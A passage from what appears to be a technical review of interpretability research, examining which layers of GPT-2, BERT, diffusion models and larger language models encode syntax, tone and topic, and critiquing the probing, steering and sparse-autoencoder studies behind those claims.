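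In a fairer design, a researcher could write "The surgeon closed the wound quickly" in eight versions, covering every combination of active or passive grammar, formal or informal wording, and medicine or banking as the topic. Each property would split the eight sentences in half, so guessing would score 50% on all three. Formality would no longer coincide with the passive, because half of the formal sentences would be active. The researcher would probe GPT-2 at the final full stop, where it has access to the whole sentence, and test the probe on words it had not seen in training, so that it could not identify the topic by recognising "wound" or "account".

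Several studies make part of this comparison. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) tests syntax in BERT with part-of-speech tagging and meaning with sentiment, but does not test topic. Its two tests also label units of text of different sizes.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes closer on syntax and topic. Its autoencoders have a high-level group of features, which training encourages to stay active from one token to the next, and a low-level group, which reconstructs what the first group leaves out. The activations of the high-level features clustered by question and by topic, while those of the low-level features clustered more by part of speech. This division is partly built into the training, since a topic usually lasts for many tokens and the part of speech changes with almost every word. The result still shows that one set of vectors can encode both properties, which a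 search for separate syntax and topic layers would miss.

### Sentiment and topic in two diffusion models

*Steering Without Breaking* measured sentiment and topic by layer in the same models, using the same kind of probe. Two of these models, MDLM and SEDD, have 124 million parameters and GPT-2's twelve-layer architecture, but they are diffusion models. A text diffusion model learns to restore hidden words, and it generates text by starting with every position hidden and filling them in over many steps. Each token can attend to tokens on both sides, as in BERT.

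The researchers took 2,000 texts for each property, hid half of the tokens at random, and averaged the vectors of all positions at each layer. They repeated this with three random selections of hidden tokens per text. For sentiment, a logistic probe had to tell positive from negative film reviews. For topic, it had to sort news articles into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. The paper numbers the layers from 0 to 11, so layer 0 is the first block and not the embeddings. These are the sentiment accuracies (%):

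| Layer | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 80.9 | 82.2 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 84.0 | 84.7 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| SEDD | 81.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 83.2 |

Topic accuracy in MDLM peaked at 79.1% in layer 11. The researchers write that topic follows a similar curve to sentiment but peaks later, and they suggest this is because topic depends on many tokens and needs deeper processing.

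The sentiment curve is too flat to locate its peak reliably. From layer 8 on, accuracy in MDLM varies by only 0.7 points, and with 2,000 texts the standard error is about 0.8 points. Comparisons between layers are somewhat more precise because all layers share the same texts, but the peak at layer 8 could easily have been at layer 11 with another sample of reviews. The rise of 3.8 points from layer 0 is probably real, but most of the information the probe can use is already present after the first block. If the topic curve is similar, as the researchers report, its peak at the last layer is equally uncertain.

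Topic can't peak later than sentiment in SEDD, because SEDD's sentiment accuracy is highest at layer 11, the last layer. The paper lists topic peaks for MDLM and for two larger diffusion models, DREAM (7 billion parameters) and LLaDA (8 billion), but not for SEDD. In both larger models, topic peaks after sentiment, at layer 23 against 17 in DREAM and at layer 28 against 23 in LLaDA. The same order in all three models is mild evidence that topic comes later. But sentiment accuracy in the two larger models stays within 0.2 points of its peak at every later layer in the paper's table, so their earlier sentiment peaks are weak evidence for that order.

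The different number of classes also affects the comparison. With balanced classes, guessing would get 50% of the reviews right but only 25% of the news articles. At its peak, the sentiment probe removes about 69% of the errors that guessing would make, and the topic probe removes about 72%. The topic probe therefore does slightly better relative to guessing, although its raw accuracy is 5.6 points lower, so the lower score isn't evidence that topic is harder for MDLM. Adjusting for guessing doesn't move either peak. The paper gives no word-count baseline for either test, so it isn't clear how much the layers add beyond recognising words like "awful" and "striker".

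Hiding half of the tokens may push topic towards the top layers, because the last layers have to make suitable words likely at every hidden position. In an article on football, these words might include "midfield" and "winger", so the averaged vector contains clues from the predicted words as well as the visible ones. Topic might therefore peak earlier in complete articles. It also seems more sensitive to hidden tokens than sentiment. Among the 50 best features for each property in MDLM's layers 5 to 7, about three quarters of the topic features separated the classes less well as more of the text was hidden, compared with only about half of the sentiment features.

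The same paper also reports the order in which topic and sentiment emerge while MDLM writes a text. The model's topic features reach half of their final rise after 2% of the steps, and its sentiment features after 23%. The topic, such as sport or business, therefore emerges well before the sentiment, such as praise or criticism, although the topic probe peaks at a later layer. The two orders don't contradict each other, because each step runs the text through all twelve layers.

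### Where the properties overlap

The researchers also looked for formality in MDLM by comparing features on formal and informal sentences. They did this only in layers 5 to 7 and did not probe formality layer by layer, so the experiment can't show whether formality is encoded earlier or later than sentiment or topic. The paper does not test syntax.

Tone and topic are hard to separate in the features. One feature in layer 7 promotes words such as "Securities", "industrial" and "regulatory". It is among the three best features for business news (Cohen's d of 0.67 between business and sport) and among the three best for formal text (d of 0.37). The formality test used news articles and readers' comments. News articles are both more formal and more often about securities, so a formality probe trained on these sentences could do well by detecting business.

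Sentiment and formality, both aspects of tone, also overlap. To steer MDLM, the researchers chose 20 features per property in each layer. At layer 5, the combined directions for positive sentiment and formal style had a cosine similarity of 0.73, and the two sets shared three features. When the researchers left out shared features, no pair of properties in any of the four models had a cosine similarity above 0.15, so most of the overlap came from a few features.

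### Where steering works

A layer where a probe detects sentiment well may not be the best place to change it. *Steering Without Breaking* tested this by adding sentiment features to three neighbouring layers at a time while the model generated text. It measured the swing, which is the difference in the share of positive texts between steering the model towards positive sentiment and steering it towards negative. A swing of 100 points would mean complete control.

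| Model | Layers steered | Swing in positive texts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 5–7 | 74.2 |
| MDLM | 7–9 | 70.3 |
| MDLM | 8–10 | 62.1 |
| MDLM | 9–11 | 59.8 |
| SEDD | 5–7 | 38.8 |
| SEDD | 8–10 | 90.8 |

In MDLM, steering works best in layers 5 to 7, just below the layers where the probe is most accurate. With 512 texts per setting, each swing has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the top two windows are hard to tell apart, but the gap between the first and the last is far too large to be due to chance. Stronger steering also made the text less natural. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, reached 51 for layers 5 to 7 but only 43 for layers 9 to 11. Some of the larger swing may therefore come from stronger steering rather than a better choice of layers, and comparing the windows at equal text quality would help to separate the two effects.

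The researchers attribute the MDLM result to distance from the output. A change at layer 5 passes through six more layers, which can build on it, while a change at layer 11 passes through none. But SEDD has the same number of layers and shows the opposite result, so distance alone cannot explain the results. The two models have the same architecture and training text but different training losses. MDLM learns to predict the hidden words directly, while SEDD learns how probable alternative words are relative to one another. The researchers conclude that the loss determines whether probing and steering favour the same layers.

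That conclusion rests on one small model per loss, and LLaDA fits it poorly. LLaDA has the same type of loss as MDLM, but its layer 26 (of layers 0 to 31) dominated steering, with a swing of 67 points by itself. Its sentiment probe is also near its best at that layer. The researchers call this a mild version of the MDLM pattern because LLaDA's strongest individual features are at layer 14. But LLaDA looks more like SEDD when probe accuracy is compared with steering, as the researchers did for MDLM.

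Topic is a simpler example of the gap. Steering MDLM towards or away from sport at layers 5 to 7 produced a 100-point swing, although the topic probe peaks at layer 11. No topic steering results are reported for other windows in MDLM, so these layers may not be the best ones, but the model can clearly use topic information well below layer 11.

The closest comparable result for syntax comes from GPT-2 small itself. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) looked for the small set of weights in each part of a model that computes whether a noun is singular or plural, and then removed that set. Linear probes for grammatical number reached their maximum accuracy early and stayed there through the rest of the network, so they could not show where the model uses this information. Removing the weights did the most damage in the MLP of the first block.

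This is good evidence that the first block matters for grammatical number, but all later layers use what that block adds, so damage there can spread further than damage anywhere else. In GPT-2 medium, removing random weights did more harm in the first block's MLP than in the second's, so the second block provides clearer evidence in that model. The study used a different model and method from the steering experiments, so we can't combine their results to conclude that the model uses syntax before sentiment.

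### Form and subject in GPT-2 small

The only direct comparison of form and subject matter in GPT-2 small is in a series of online forum posts. The author ran short texts through the model and examined its activations with ready-made sparse autoencoders. The first post covers seven categories of text, including Python code, mathematics, social media posts and formal English, at layers 6, 8, 10 and 11 (counting from 0). It reports that the most active feature for a category changed at every layer and that activations were two to three times as large at layer 11 as at layer 6.

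Neither finding is much evidence of which layers encode a property. Each layer has its own autoencoder and features, so the top features at layers 6 and 8 had to be different. We would also expect larger activations at later layers if GPT-2's vectors grow with depth, as OLMo's do. A more useful observation in the first post is that many of the most selective features seemed to respond to symbols and notation rather than to what the text was about.

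In the second post, the author tested this with 241 matched sets of texts, roughly 34 per category. Most sets had three versions of the same content. For simple arithmetic, these were a symbolic version ("8-3"), a verbal one ("Eight minus three") and a prose one ("Three less than eight"). For each category and version, the author gave every feature a score:

specialist score = (texts in the group that activate it strongly) − (texts in other categories that do)

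The most selective features mostly depended on the form in which the content was written. One feature was the most selective for symbolic arithmetic, and another was the most selective for both the verbal and prose versions. Across all categories at layer 11, the author compared the top five features for different versions of the same content, dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two lists combined. The average was 0.13. Two lists that share one feature score 1/9, or 0.11, so different versions typically had about one top feature in common.

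The paper concludes that specialist features detect form. That is right for most of them, but the lists still share one feature in five, far more than chance would produce. The autoencoder has 24,576 features, so two random lists of five would almost never overlap. The low overlap is more convincing because the scoring didn't penalize a feature for responding to other versions of the same content. A feature that responded to arithmetic in every form would have scored at least as well as one that responded only to "8-3".

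When the author compared all 24,576 features together, different versions of the same content had an average cosine similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for texts from different categories. The full set of activations thus grouped the texts by subject, whereas the strongest features had separated them by form. The author suggests that GPT-2 may have a "two-tier" structure, with a few strong detectors of form above many weaker features that together represent meaning, but describes this as unproven.

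Shared vocabulary could explain much of the grouping. "That's so funny" and "That's very funny" have most of their words in common, as do two descriptions of the same integral, so a model that only tracked which words occur would also group them. Comparing versions with no words in common, such as "8-3" and "Eight minus three", would be a stricter test of meaning, but the average of 0.50 combines all kinds of pairs.

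The experiment's categories also don't match syntax, tone and topic. "2+2" and "two plus two" differ in notation, not in grammar. The versions of the formal texts differ in tone ("Pursuant to Article 12" against "According to Article 12"), and some of the conversational ones differ in grammatical person. "Formal" and "conversational" are kinds of tone, but in the experiment they count as subjects, alongside mathematics. The experiment does show that in GPT-2 small the most selective features are a poor guide to everything a layer contains, which matters for any survey of neurons or features by depth.

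The author has moderate to high confidence in the method and low confidence that the findings apply to more modern models. A more serious limit for ordering syntax, tone and topic by depth is that the main comparisons use layer 11 and neither post examines layers below 6. The second post mentions that selective features appeared at earlier layers for texts with many symbols than for ordinary prose. Emojis and mathematical signs are easy to recognise from single tokens, so this difference again seems to reflect how hard each kind of text is to recognise.

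### Syntax and meaning in larger models

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) compares syntax with meaning at every layer, using the same set of about 2,000 sentences for both. The main model, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters, and the smallest, Pythia-6.9B, is about 50 times the size of GPT-2 small. However, the method is simple enough to use on a small model, and it separates syntax from meaning more carefully than most methods do.

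Each sentence has six to ten words. For "We must carefully observe the rules", the researchers collected sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "We can barely see the stars". They also had language models write an English paraphrase with a different structure ("The rules must be followed with care") and translate the sentence into six languages.

Averaging the vectors of sentences with the same structure gives a syntactic centroid, S. The sentences differ in meaning, so their meanings should largely cancel out and leave the shared structure. Averaging the vectors of the six translations likewise gives a semantic centroid, T. To remove syntax from a sentence's vector X, the researchers subtract its component along S, as Elazar and colleagues did with the direction of a probe. For example, if X is (3, 1) and S is (2, 0), the component of X along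 S is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1). Subtracting the component of X along T removes meaning.

To measure similarity, the researchers found the nearest neighbour of each original sentence among the other originals and checked whether the matching sentences in the second set were also close to each other. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always correspond and 0 if the two sets are unrelated.

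Sentences with the same structure scored above 0.7 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3 when the vectors of their last six tokens were joined end to end. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and fell clearly only at the last layer. Syntax was therefore spread across all layers, while meaning was concentrated in the middle. In Gemma 3 12B, meaning peaked much earlier and a deep dip followed, so "central" describes some models better than others.

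The method of combining tokens affects which properties score well. When the researchers averaged the last tokens instead of joining them, syntax scores fell because averaging loses word order, and paraphrase scores rose because paraphrases usually change the word order. Many of the probes described earlier use averaged vectors, which gives tone and topic an advantage over syntax at every layer.

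The two tests also differ in difficulty. Sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech often have words like "the" and "must" in the same places, so a model can match them partly from its embeddings. The paraphrases had to differ in structure from the original and could not share too many words with it, so the scores for meaning rise late partly because of how the researchers built the test. Acevedo and colleagues similarly explain the low early scores by saying that paraphrases look different on the surface until the model has combined their words.

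Their removal experiments are less vulnerable to this problem. Removing the semantic centroid hardly affected the similarity of sentences with the same structure, and removing a centroid from an unrelated sentence had about the same effect. Removing the syntactic centroid noticeably lowered the similarity of paraphrases, especially in the central layers. The researchers suggest that grammar carries part of the meaning, such as which noun is the subject of the verb, while a sentence's structure doesn't depend on what the sentence is about.

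A second pair of tests confirms only half of this asymmetry. In one, the researchers trained a linear probe to identify a sentence's structure from 96 possibilities. In the other, they checked whether the correct paraphrase was among the three sentences closest to the original. The table gives the best result from any layer, as a percentage.

| Model | Structure: nothing removed | Meaning removed | Syntax removed | Paraphrase: nothing removed | Meaning removed | Syntax removed |
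|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85 | 85 | 10 | 85 | 66 | 90 |
| Qwen2-7B | 82 | 82 | 1 | 91 | 66 | 92 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86 | 86 | 1 | 55 | 42 | 64 |

Removing meaning again left syntax intact. But removing syntax made the correct paraphrase slightly easier to find, whereas the neighbourhood measure had shown a loss. This may be because the correct paraphrase differs in structure from the original, so wrong candidates with a similar structure can come out closer until syntax is removed. Both measures suggest that syntax is independent of meaning in these models, but only the neighbourhood measure suggests that meaning depends on syntax. Each figure comes from a single run. It is also the best result across all layers, so the table doesn't show where the effects occur.

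Meaning also differs from topic. "The surgeon closed the wound" and "The surgeon reopened the wound" have the same topic but opposite meanings, and a model must distinguish them to pass a paraphrase test. A model could encode a sentence's topic in its first layers and who did what to whom only in its middle layers. The peak for meaning in the middle layers is therefore not evidence that topic peaks in the middle or late layers. It also doesn't show which layers encode tone, because the paraphrases were not matched for tone.

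*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* also supports the separation of syntax from meaning. The researchers trained a linear transformation that divides a model's vector into a part for syntax, a part for meaning and a remainder. They trained it on paraphrases and on sentences with the same grammatical template but different words. They then tested on new sentences whether the nearest neighbours in each part shared the intended property. Syntax and meaning separated even though they used the same neurons. The researchers used the penultimate layer unless they state otherwise, so this result doesn't show how the separation changes with depth. The transformation was also trained to separate the two, so the model itself may not keep them apart when it predicts words.

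## How far the findings carry over to other models

In GPT-2 small, clustering separates adverbs by sentiment best at layer 6 of 12. If the best layer is at the same relative depth in other models, it should be layer 12 of 24 in GPT-2 medium. Tigges and colleagues found that it was layer 11, close to this prediction.

Using these findings to predict which layers of another model encode a property requires three assumptions. The first is that a second GPT-2 small, trained from a different random start, would give the same result. The second is that relative depth is the right way to match layers in models of different sizes. The third is that differences in architecture, training objective, training text and language don't change the relative depth at which a model encodes the property. The two GPT-2 models share all four, so their agreement mainly supports the assumption about relative depth.

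The order in which two properties appear across layers is more likely to carry over to another model than the specific layers that encode them. For example, if syntax and topic are both encoded two layers later in another model, their order stays the same.

### Training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 small trained on the same data from different random starting weights. For each neuron in the first copy, they searched every other copy for the neuron whose activations had the highest correlation with its own over 100 million tokens. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons' activations rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

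Among 36,864 candidates, some neuron will correlate with the first one by luck. As a baseline, the researchers mixed the neurons of each layer with a random matrix and searched again among the mixtures. They then calculated

excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures)

and called a neuron universal if the result was above 0.5. In GPT-2 small, 4.16% of the neurons passed, or about 1,530. The share was 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

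The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and the share of neurons counted as universal depends heavily on it. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, studied five copies of GPT-2 small at three points in training. After 300,000 steps, 5.7% of neurons were universal with a cut-off of 0.5, compared with 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. They compared the first copy with one other copy at a time, so a neuron didn't need a good match in all of them, which may explain why their share at 0.5 is higher than 4.16%.

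A description of a single neuron in GPT-2 small will therefore usually not apply to any neuron in another copy. Results from linear probes could still carry over. Suppose the second copy's vectors at some layer are the first copy's vectors x, rotated by a matrix R. The individual coordinates would then hardly match. But if w is the direction a probe reads in the first copy, a probe in the second copy can read Rw, and

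(Rw) · (Rx) = w · x

Both probes give every text the same score, so their accuracy is identical. Accuracy by layer could therefore be the same in every copy, even though only a small share of neurons is universal. Testing this would require probing all five copies. The 20 random seeds in Niu and colleagues' study of BERT changed only the probe, not BERT itself.

There is some evidence that depth is more repeatable than individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron's closest match in another copy of the model tended to be at a similar depth. They also sorted the universal neurons into families. Neurons for particular words were mostly in the first two layers, and neurons for a token's position were in the first three. Neurons that respond to plurals, negation or verb forms were not concentrated in any part of the network, so the syntactic neurons that recur most reliably do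 not support the idea of a syntax layer. However, these families include only the few per cent of neurons that passed the test for universality.

In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that make a coherent set of words, such as years, more likely in the output became more common from about the middle layer on. In the last few layers, neurons that make such sets less likely were more common. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

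Nandan and colleagues also looked at whether universal neurons stay universal as training continues. Over 90% of those in GPT-2 small's last two layers did. The share was lower in the model's lower middle layers (2 to 5, counting from 0).

Nandan and colleagues' other main result is harder to accept. When they set the universal neurons to zero, GPT-2's predictions changed substantially, most of all for neurons in the first layer. When they set all the other neurons to zero, the predictions hardly changed. But the other neurons make up about 94% of the neurons in GPT-2's MLPs, and the smallest Gemma 3 model needs more than a third of its neurons for each token. If they set only a smaller control group to zero, the result would be more plausible, but it would be weaker evidence of how much GPT-2 depends on universal neurons.

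### Matching layers by relative depth

*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* used probes to identify the kind of task in a prompt (sentiment, arithmetic or question answering). Probe accuracy rose with depth in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. In DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2 small with only six layers, it peaked around layers 5 and 6, which is also at the top of the model. The paper describes this as a peak in the middle layers and suggests that compression caused it. When layers are compared by relative depth, the results for the three models are more similar than the paper's interpretation suggests.

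The accuracies are less consistent. The paper concludes that probes can identify the task more easily in larger models, but probes on the final layer scored 67% in DistilGPT-2, 60% in GPT-2 small and 73% in GPT-2 medium. In the layer-by-layer experiment, which used the same three kinds of task, probes on GPT-2 medium's last layers scored nearly 90%. These differences make it risky to rely on more than the general shape of the curves.

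Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, found a case where relative depth works only in part. Bogdan compared Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (80 layers). In the simplest experiment, the model read a text such as "An apple", and a classifier predicted from the model's vectors whether the object had a certain property, such as being edible. In others, the classifier predicted whether two things were related, as a church and an organ are, or whether an analogy was valid. For example, "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" is valid, but becomes invalid if the egg and the chicken are swapped.

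In the 28-layer model, properties of single objects were clearest in layers 2 to 7, relations in layers 8 to 12, and analogies in layers 10 to 15. In the 80-layer model, relations and analogies each had two peaks. The third column below shows where the larger model's peaks would be if they fell at the same relative depth as in the smaller model.

| What the classifier had to recognise | Peak in the 28-layer model | Same relative depth in 80 layers | Peaks in the 80-layer model |
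|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two things | 8–12 | 23–34 | 12–16 and 25–33 |
| Valid analogy | 10–15 | 29–43 | 12–16 and 25–33 |

For relations, relative depth predicts the second peak well but not the first, which is closer to the original layer numbers. The larger model may process relations in about as many layers as the smaller one, and then again in later layers. A study that reports only the best layer could place relations at a relative depth of about 0.18 or 0.36 in the same model, depending on which peak is higher.

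Bogdan attributes the double peak to scale, but it is hard to be sure with only one model of each size. Only the larger model had also been further trained to follow instructions. The double peaks were clearest in the outputs of attention and the MLPs, so a study that probes only the residual stream might show them less distinctly. None of the tests concerned syntax, tone or topic.

Bogdan also added about 100 words of filler after each short text and probed the last word of the filler. In the 28-layer model, this moved the peaks to deeper layers. The same kind of filler placed before the text had almost no effect, so input length can't be the reason. A more likely explanation is that attention has to carry the information from the relevant words to the word being probed. Even in the same model, a probe for tone could therefore peak in a deeper layer on a review with the opinion at the start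 than on one with the opinion at the end.

The third post in the forum series on GPT-2 small, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, repeats the earlier comparison of form and subject on Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. The author used sparse autoencoders at layers 6, 8, 10 and 11 of GPT-2 small and at layers 23, 30, 37 and 41 of Gemma, counting from 0. In both models, these layers are at relative depths of about 0.6, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. Texts on the same subject clustered together at all four layers of GPT-2, but only at the last one in Gemma.

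If this is right, relative depth is a poor guide to which layers encode topic. But the autoencoders also differ. Gemma's activated between 7 and 38% of their features on a text, and GPT-2's only about 1%. When many features are active, any two texts will share a lot of them. Average similarity was 0.70 in Gemma and 0.14 in GPT-2 for texts on different subjects, and 0.83 and 0.50 for texts on the same subject. The gap that reveals clustering was therefore much smaller in Gemma (0.13 against 0.37), and at lower layers it may have been too small to notice. The author also writes that topic clustering emerges early in GPT-2, but the lowest layer in the comparison is already past the model's midpoint.

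The two models were more alike in what their most selective features detect. In both, different versions of the same content shared few of these features, with an average overlap of 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.18 in Gemma. The finding that these features mostly respond to form therefore also holds in Gemma, which is about 70 times as large as GPT-2. The comparison doesn't show at which depth such features first appear.

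### Training objective and architecture

Models with the same number of layers can also differ. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) compares BERT-base with versions of XLNet and ELECTRA of the same size, with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. BERT is trained to restore hidden words, XLNet to predict the words of a text one after another in a random order, and ELECTRA to detect whether each token is the original or a replacement from a second model.

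The researchers tested five tasks: dependency labels, named entities, semantic roles, coreference, and relations between nouns, such as an object and its destination. They measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with the help of a probe (the minimum description length, or MDL) and compared this with sending the labels without a probe:

compression = N log₂(K) / MDL

Here N is the number of examples and K the number of possible labels. A compression of 1 means that the vectors are of no help, and higher values mean that the property is easier to extract. To summarise a curve in one number, the researchers averaged the layer numbers, weighted by compression c:

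centre of gravity = Σ ℓ·c(ℓ) / Σ c(ℓ)

In BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, compression was low in the first layers, rose towards the middle and fell again near the end. The centre of gravity, calculated from the embeddings (layer 0) to layer 12, was lower in XLNet than in BERT and higher in ELECTRA. All three models have 12 layers, so using relative depth would not remove these differences.

The centre of gravity can move only slightly even when the peak moves a lot. If the compression is 15 at layers 4 to 6 and 5 everywhere else, the centre of gravity is 5.7. If the high values move up to layers 8 to 10, it rises only to 6.9. The peak has moved four layers but the centre little more than one, because the other layers also count and pull the average towards the middle.

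Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the training objective causes the difference. The last layers of BERT and XLNet convert their vectors back into particular words, which may displace other information. ELECTRA is trained to classify whether each word fits its context, so grammar and meaning stay useful through the last layer. This agrees with the evidence from the diffusion models MDLM and SEDD, where a different training loss went with a different best place for steering. But XLNet also has a different architecture from BERT, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

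Further training can also change which layers encode linguistic information. The researchers fine-tuned all three models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Afterwards, the centres of gravity were usually at lower layers, probably because the last layers had lost linguistic information as they adapted to the new task. XLNet changed considerably and ELECTRA only slightly. A result for the original BERT-base may therefore not apply to a version fine-tuned to classify reviews.

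Fayyaz and colleagues also identified a problem with comparing models by the older centre of gravity, which Tenney and colleagues based on the weights in a probe that reads all the layers at once. Such a probe works with a mixture of the layers' vectors:

mixture = s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s₁₂h₁₂

If the numbers in h₀ are ten times smaller than those in the other layers, s₀ has to be ten times larger for layer 0 to contribute equally. In XLNet, the embeddings are far smaller than the vectors of the later layers. An earlier study found a large weight on XLNet's embeddings in a coreference task and concluded that the model relies on them heavily, but the large weight may only have offset their small size. BERT's vectors vary much less in size, so the problem is milder there.

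None of the five tasks concerns tone or topic. The general shift between models also doesn't rule out a stable order, because the layers that encode grammar and meaning could shift together.

### Other languages

Most of the research on syntax covers only English, so the layers it reports could depend on features of English such as its fairly fixed word order. Li and Subramani tested whether the layers that encode word identity and inflection vary by language, using English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. Their 25 models include six from the Goldfish series, each trained on a single language. These six differ in language but have the same architecture (12 layers and 124 million parameters) and the same amount of training text (200 million tokens).

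In all six languages, word identity became harder to read after the first layers, but the rate of decline varied a lot. Linear probe accuracy fell from 95 to 25% in Turkish, but only to between 60 and 80% in Russian. Models of English differed almost as much. Accuracy fell from 90 to 30% in DeBERTa-v3-large, but much less in Pythia-6.9B. Nonlinear probe accuracy declined less steeply, so later layers still hold some of the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

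Inflection showed no such decline. Linear probes scored between 90 and 100% at every layer in most models and languages, and between 85 and 92% in Turkish, which builds words from long chains of suffixes. Small neural networks used as probes gave nearly the same flat curve. Only random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees, did worse in deeper layers, with scores between 65 and 90%.

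The inflection result carries over well partly because it doesn't depend on which layer is best. When every layer scores above 90%, two models can have different best layers even if they process inflection the same way. But the result covers only one part of syntax, and Li and Subramani did not test tone or topic.

*What's so special about BERT's layers* (2020) compares a Dutch version of BERT with multilingual BERT, using probes for four tasks. Both models roughly followed the order found in the original BERT, with basic grammatical tasks before more complex ones, but the most informative layers were consistently lower in multilingual BERT than in single-language models. Even the order is only approximate, since a closer look at parts of speech led the researchers to question whether the layers form a neat pipeline.

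### How test sentences can change the order

Two studies can also disagree because they used different sentences. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) tested this on BERT-base with seven tasks. They used the expected layer, an average of layer numbers weighted by how much each layer improves a probe. They sorted the examples by context length, the distance between the first and last token that the probe has to consider. This distance is short for a link between neighbouring words and long for a pronoun far from its antecedent.

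For several tasks, including dependencies and coreference, the expected layer rose with context length. The mix of short and long examples therefore affects the average, as in this invented case:

| Task | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 3 | 6 | 80% | 5.4 |
| Named entities | 4 | 7 | 10% | 4.3 |

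Dependencies come one layer earlier than named entities at both lengths, but later overall because most of the dependency examples are long. Slobodkin and colleagues found that the real data can produce the same reversal. When both came from the same range of lengths, BERT's expected layer was lower for dependencies than for named entities. It was higher for dependencies when those of length 9 or more were compared with named entities of length 3 to 5.

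The researchers could get 196 different rankings of the seven tasks from the same model by choosing different mixtures of lengths for each task. That is about 4% of the 5,040 possible rankings, so BERT constrains the order but still allows many different ones. In a less extreme test, giving two tasks the same distribution of lengths changed the gap between their expected layers by as much as 1.24 layers, and reversed the order for some pairs.

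Differences in text length are especially likely to distort comparisons of syntax, tone and topic, because researchers often test syntax on pairs of nearby words, sentiment on sentences or reviews, and topic on whole articles. If longer contexts tend to need more layers, these differences alone could produce the commonly reported order of syntax first, then tone, then topic. When two models appear to order them differently, the cause may be the test data rather than the models. Slobodkin and colleagues recommend reporting the expected layer separately for each range of context lengths, which would reveal such cases.

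### Stages that many models share

Models look more alike when researchers describe broad stages instead of single layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models typically kept 72 to 95% of their accuracy in predicting the next token without retraining, but interventions on the first layer ruined every model's predictions. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same.

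In the middle layers, swapping did less damage than deleting. The update rule of the residual stream helps to explain why. If f and g are the additions made by two neighbouring layers, the normal and the swapped order give

normal: x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

swapped: x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))

If neither layer depends much on what the other has just added, running them in either order gives a result close to x + f(x) + g(x), where x is the input and f(x) and g(x) are what the first and second layers add. Deleting the first layer leaves x + g(x), without the first layer's contribution.

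Lad and colleagues propose four stages based on these and other experiments. In the first, the model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in the early layers concentrates on the nearest tokens, and some heads join the pieces of long words such as "refurbishments". In the second stage, the model builds up features of meaning. A probe that classified whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences was most accurate in the middle layers. The third stage starts around the midpoint and turns these features into predictions. Neurons that promote particular words become common in this stage and are most frequent at about 85% of the model's depth. In the last stage, other neurons suppress unlikely words.

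The evidence covers models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so the stages carry over much better than most results about single layers. The details still depend on the model family. Lad and colleagues say the first layer's output depends only on the current token. This is true of the first MLP in Pythia, but Gibson's topic neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small respond to earlier words.

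Other work also found that the middle layers stand out. Kowshik and Loftus (2024) report in *Transformer Stages* that Emily Cheng and colleagues estimated the number of independent ways the vectors vary at each layer of five models. Although each vector had 4,096 coordinates, the estimates were in the tens, with a peak in the middle layers. Around the peak, syntax and meaning were easier to read with probes, and surface features were harder to read. The peak did not appear in untrained models or on random text. It was higher and came earlier in better models, so a model's quality can affect where the peak occurs.

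This peak may be compatible with Li and Subramani's finding that a few directions account for most of the variance in GPT-2's middle layers, because a few extreme coordinates can produce most of it even if the others vary in many ways. They also cite Oscar Skean and colleagues, who found that intermediate layers of recent models are often more useful for new tasks than the final layer. That is a reason to try the middle layers first when training a classifier, but it doesn't show which property is clearest there.

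### Why a stage does not determine a layer

Knowing the four stages would not be enough to predict the best layers for syntactic features in another model. In GPT-2 small, the best layer is 3 for parts of speech, 5 for a word's grammatical role and 8 for the role of the next word. These layers are only two or three apart, while each stage, if all four were equal, would cover three layers in GPT-2 small and 20 in an 80-layer model.

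The stages describe what layers mostly do, and a property can be present in the residual stream well before or after the stage where one would expect it. In GPT-2 small, for example, sentiment can be read at the word "wonderful" before the first stage begins, but it reaches the final "is" in the film-review template only in the last four layers.

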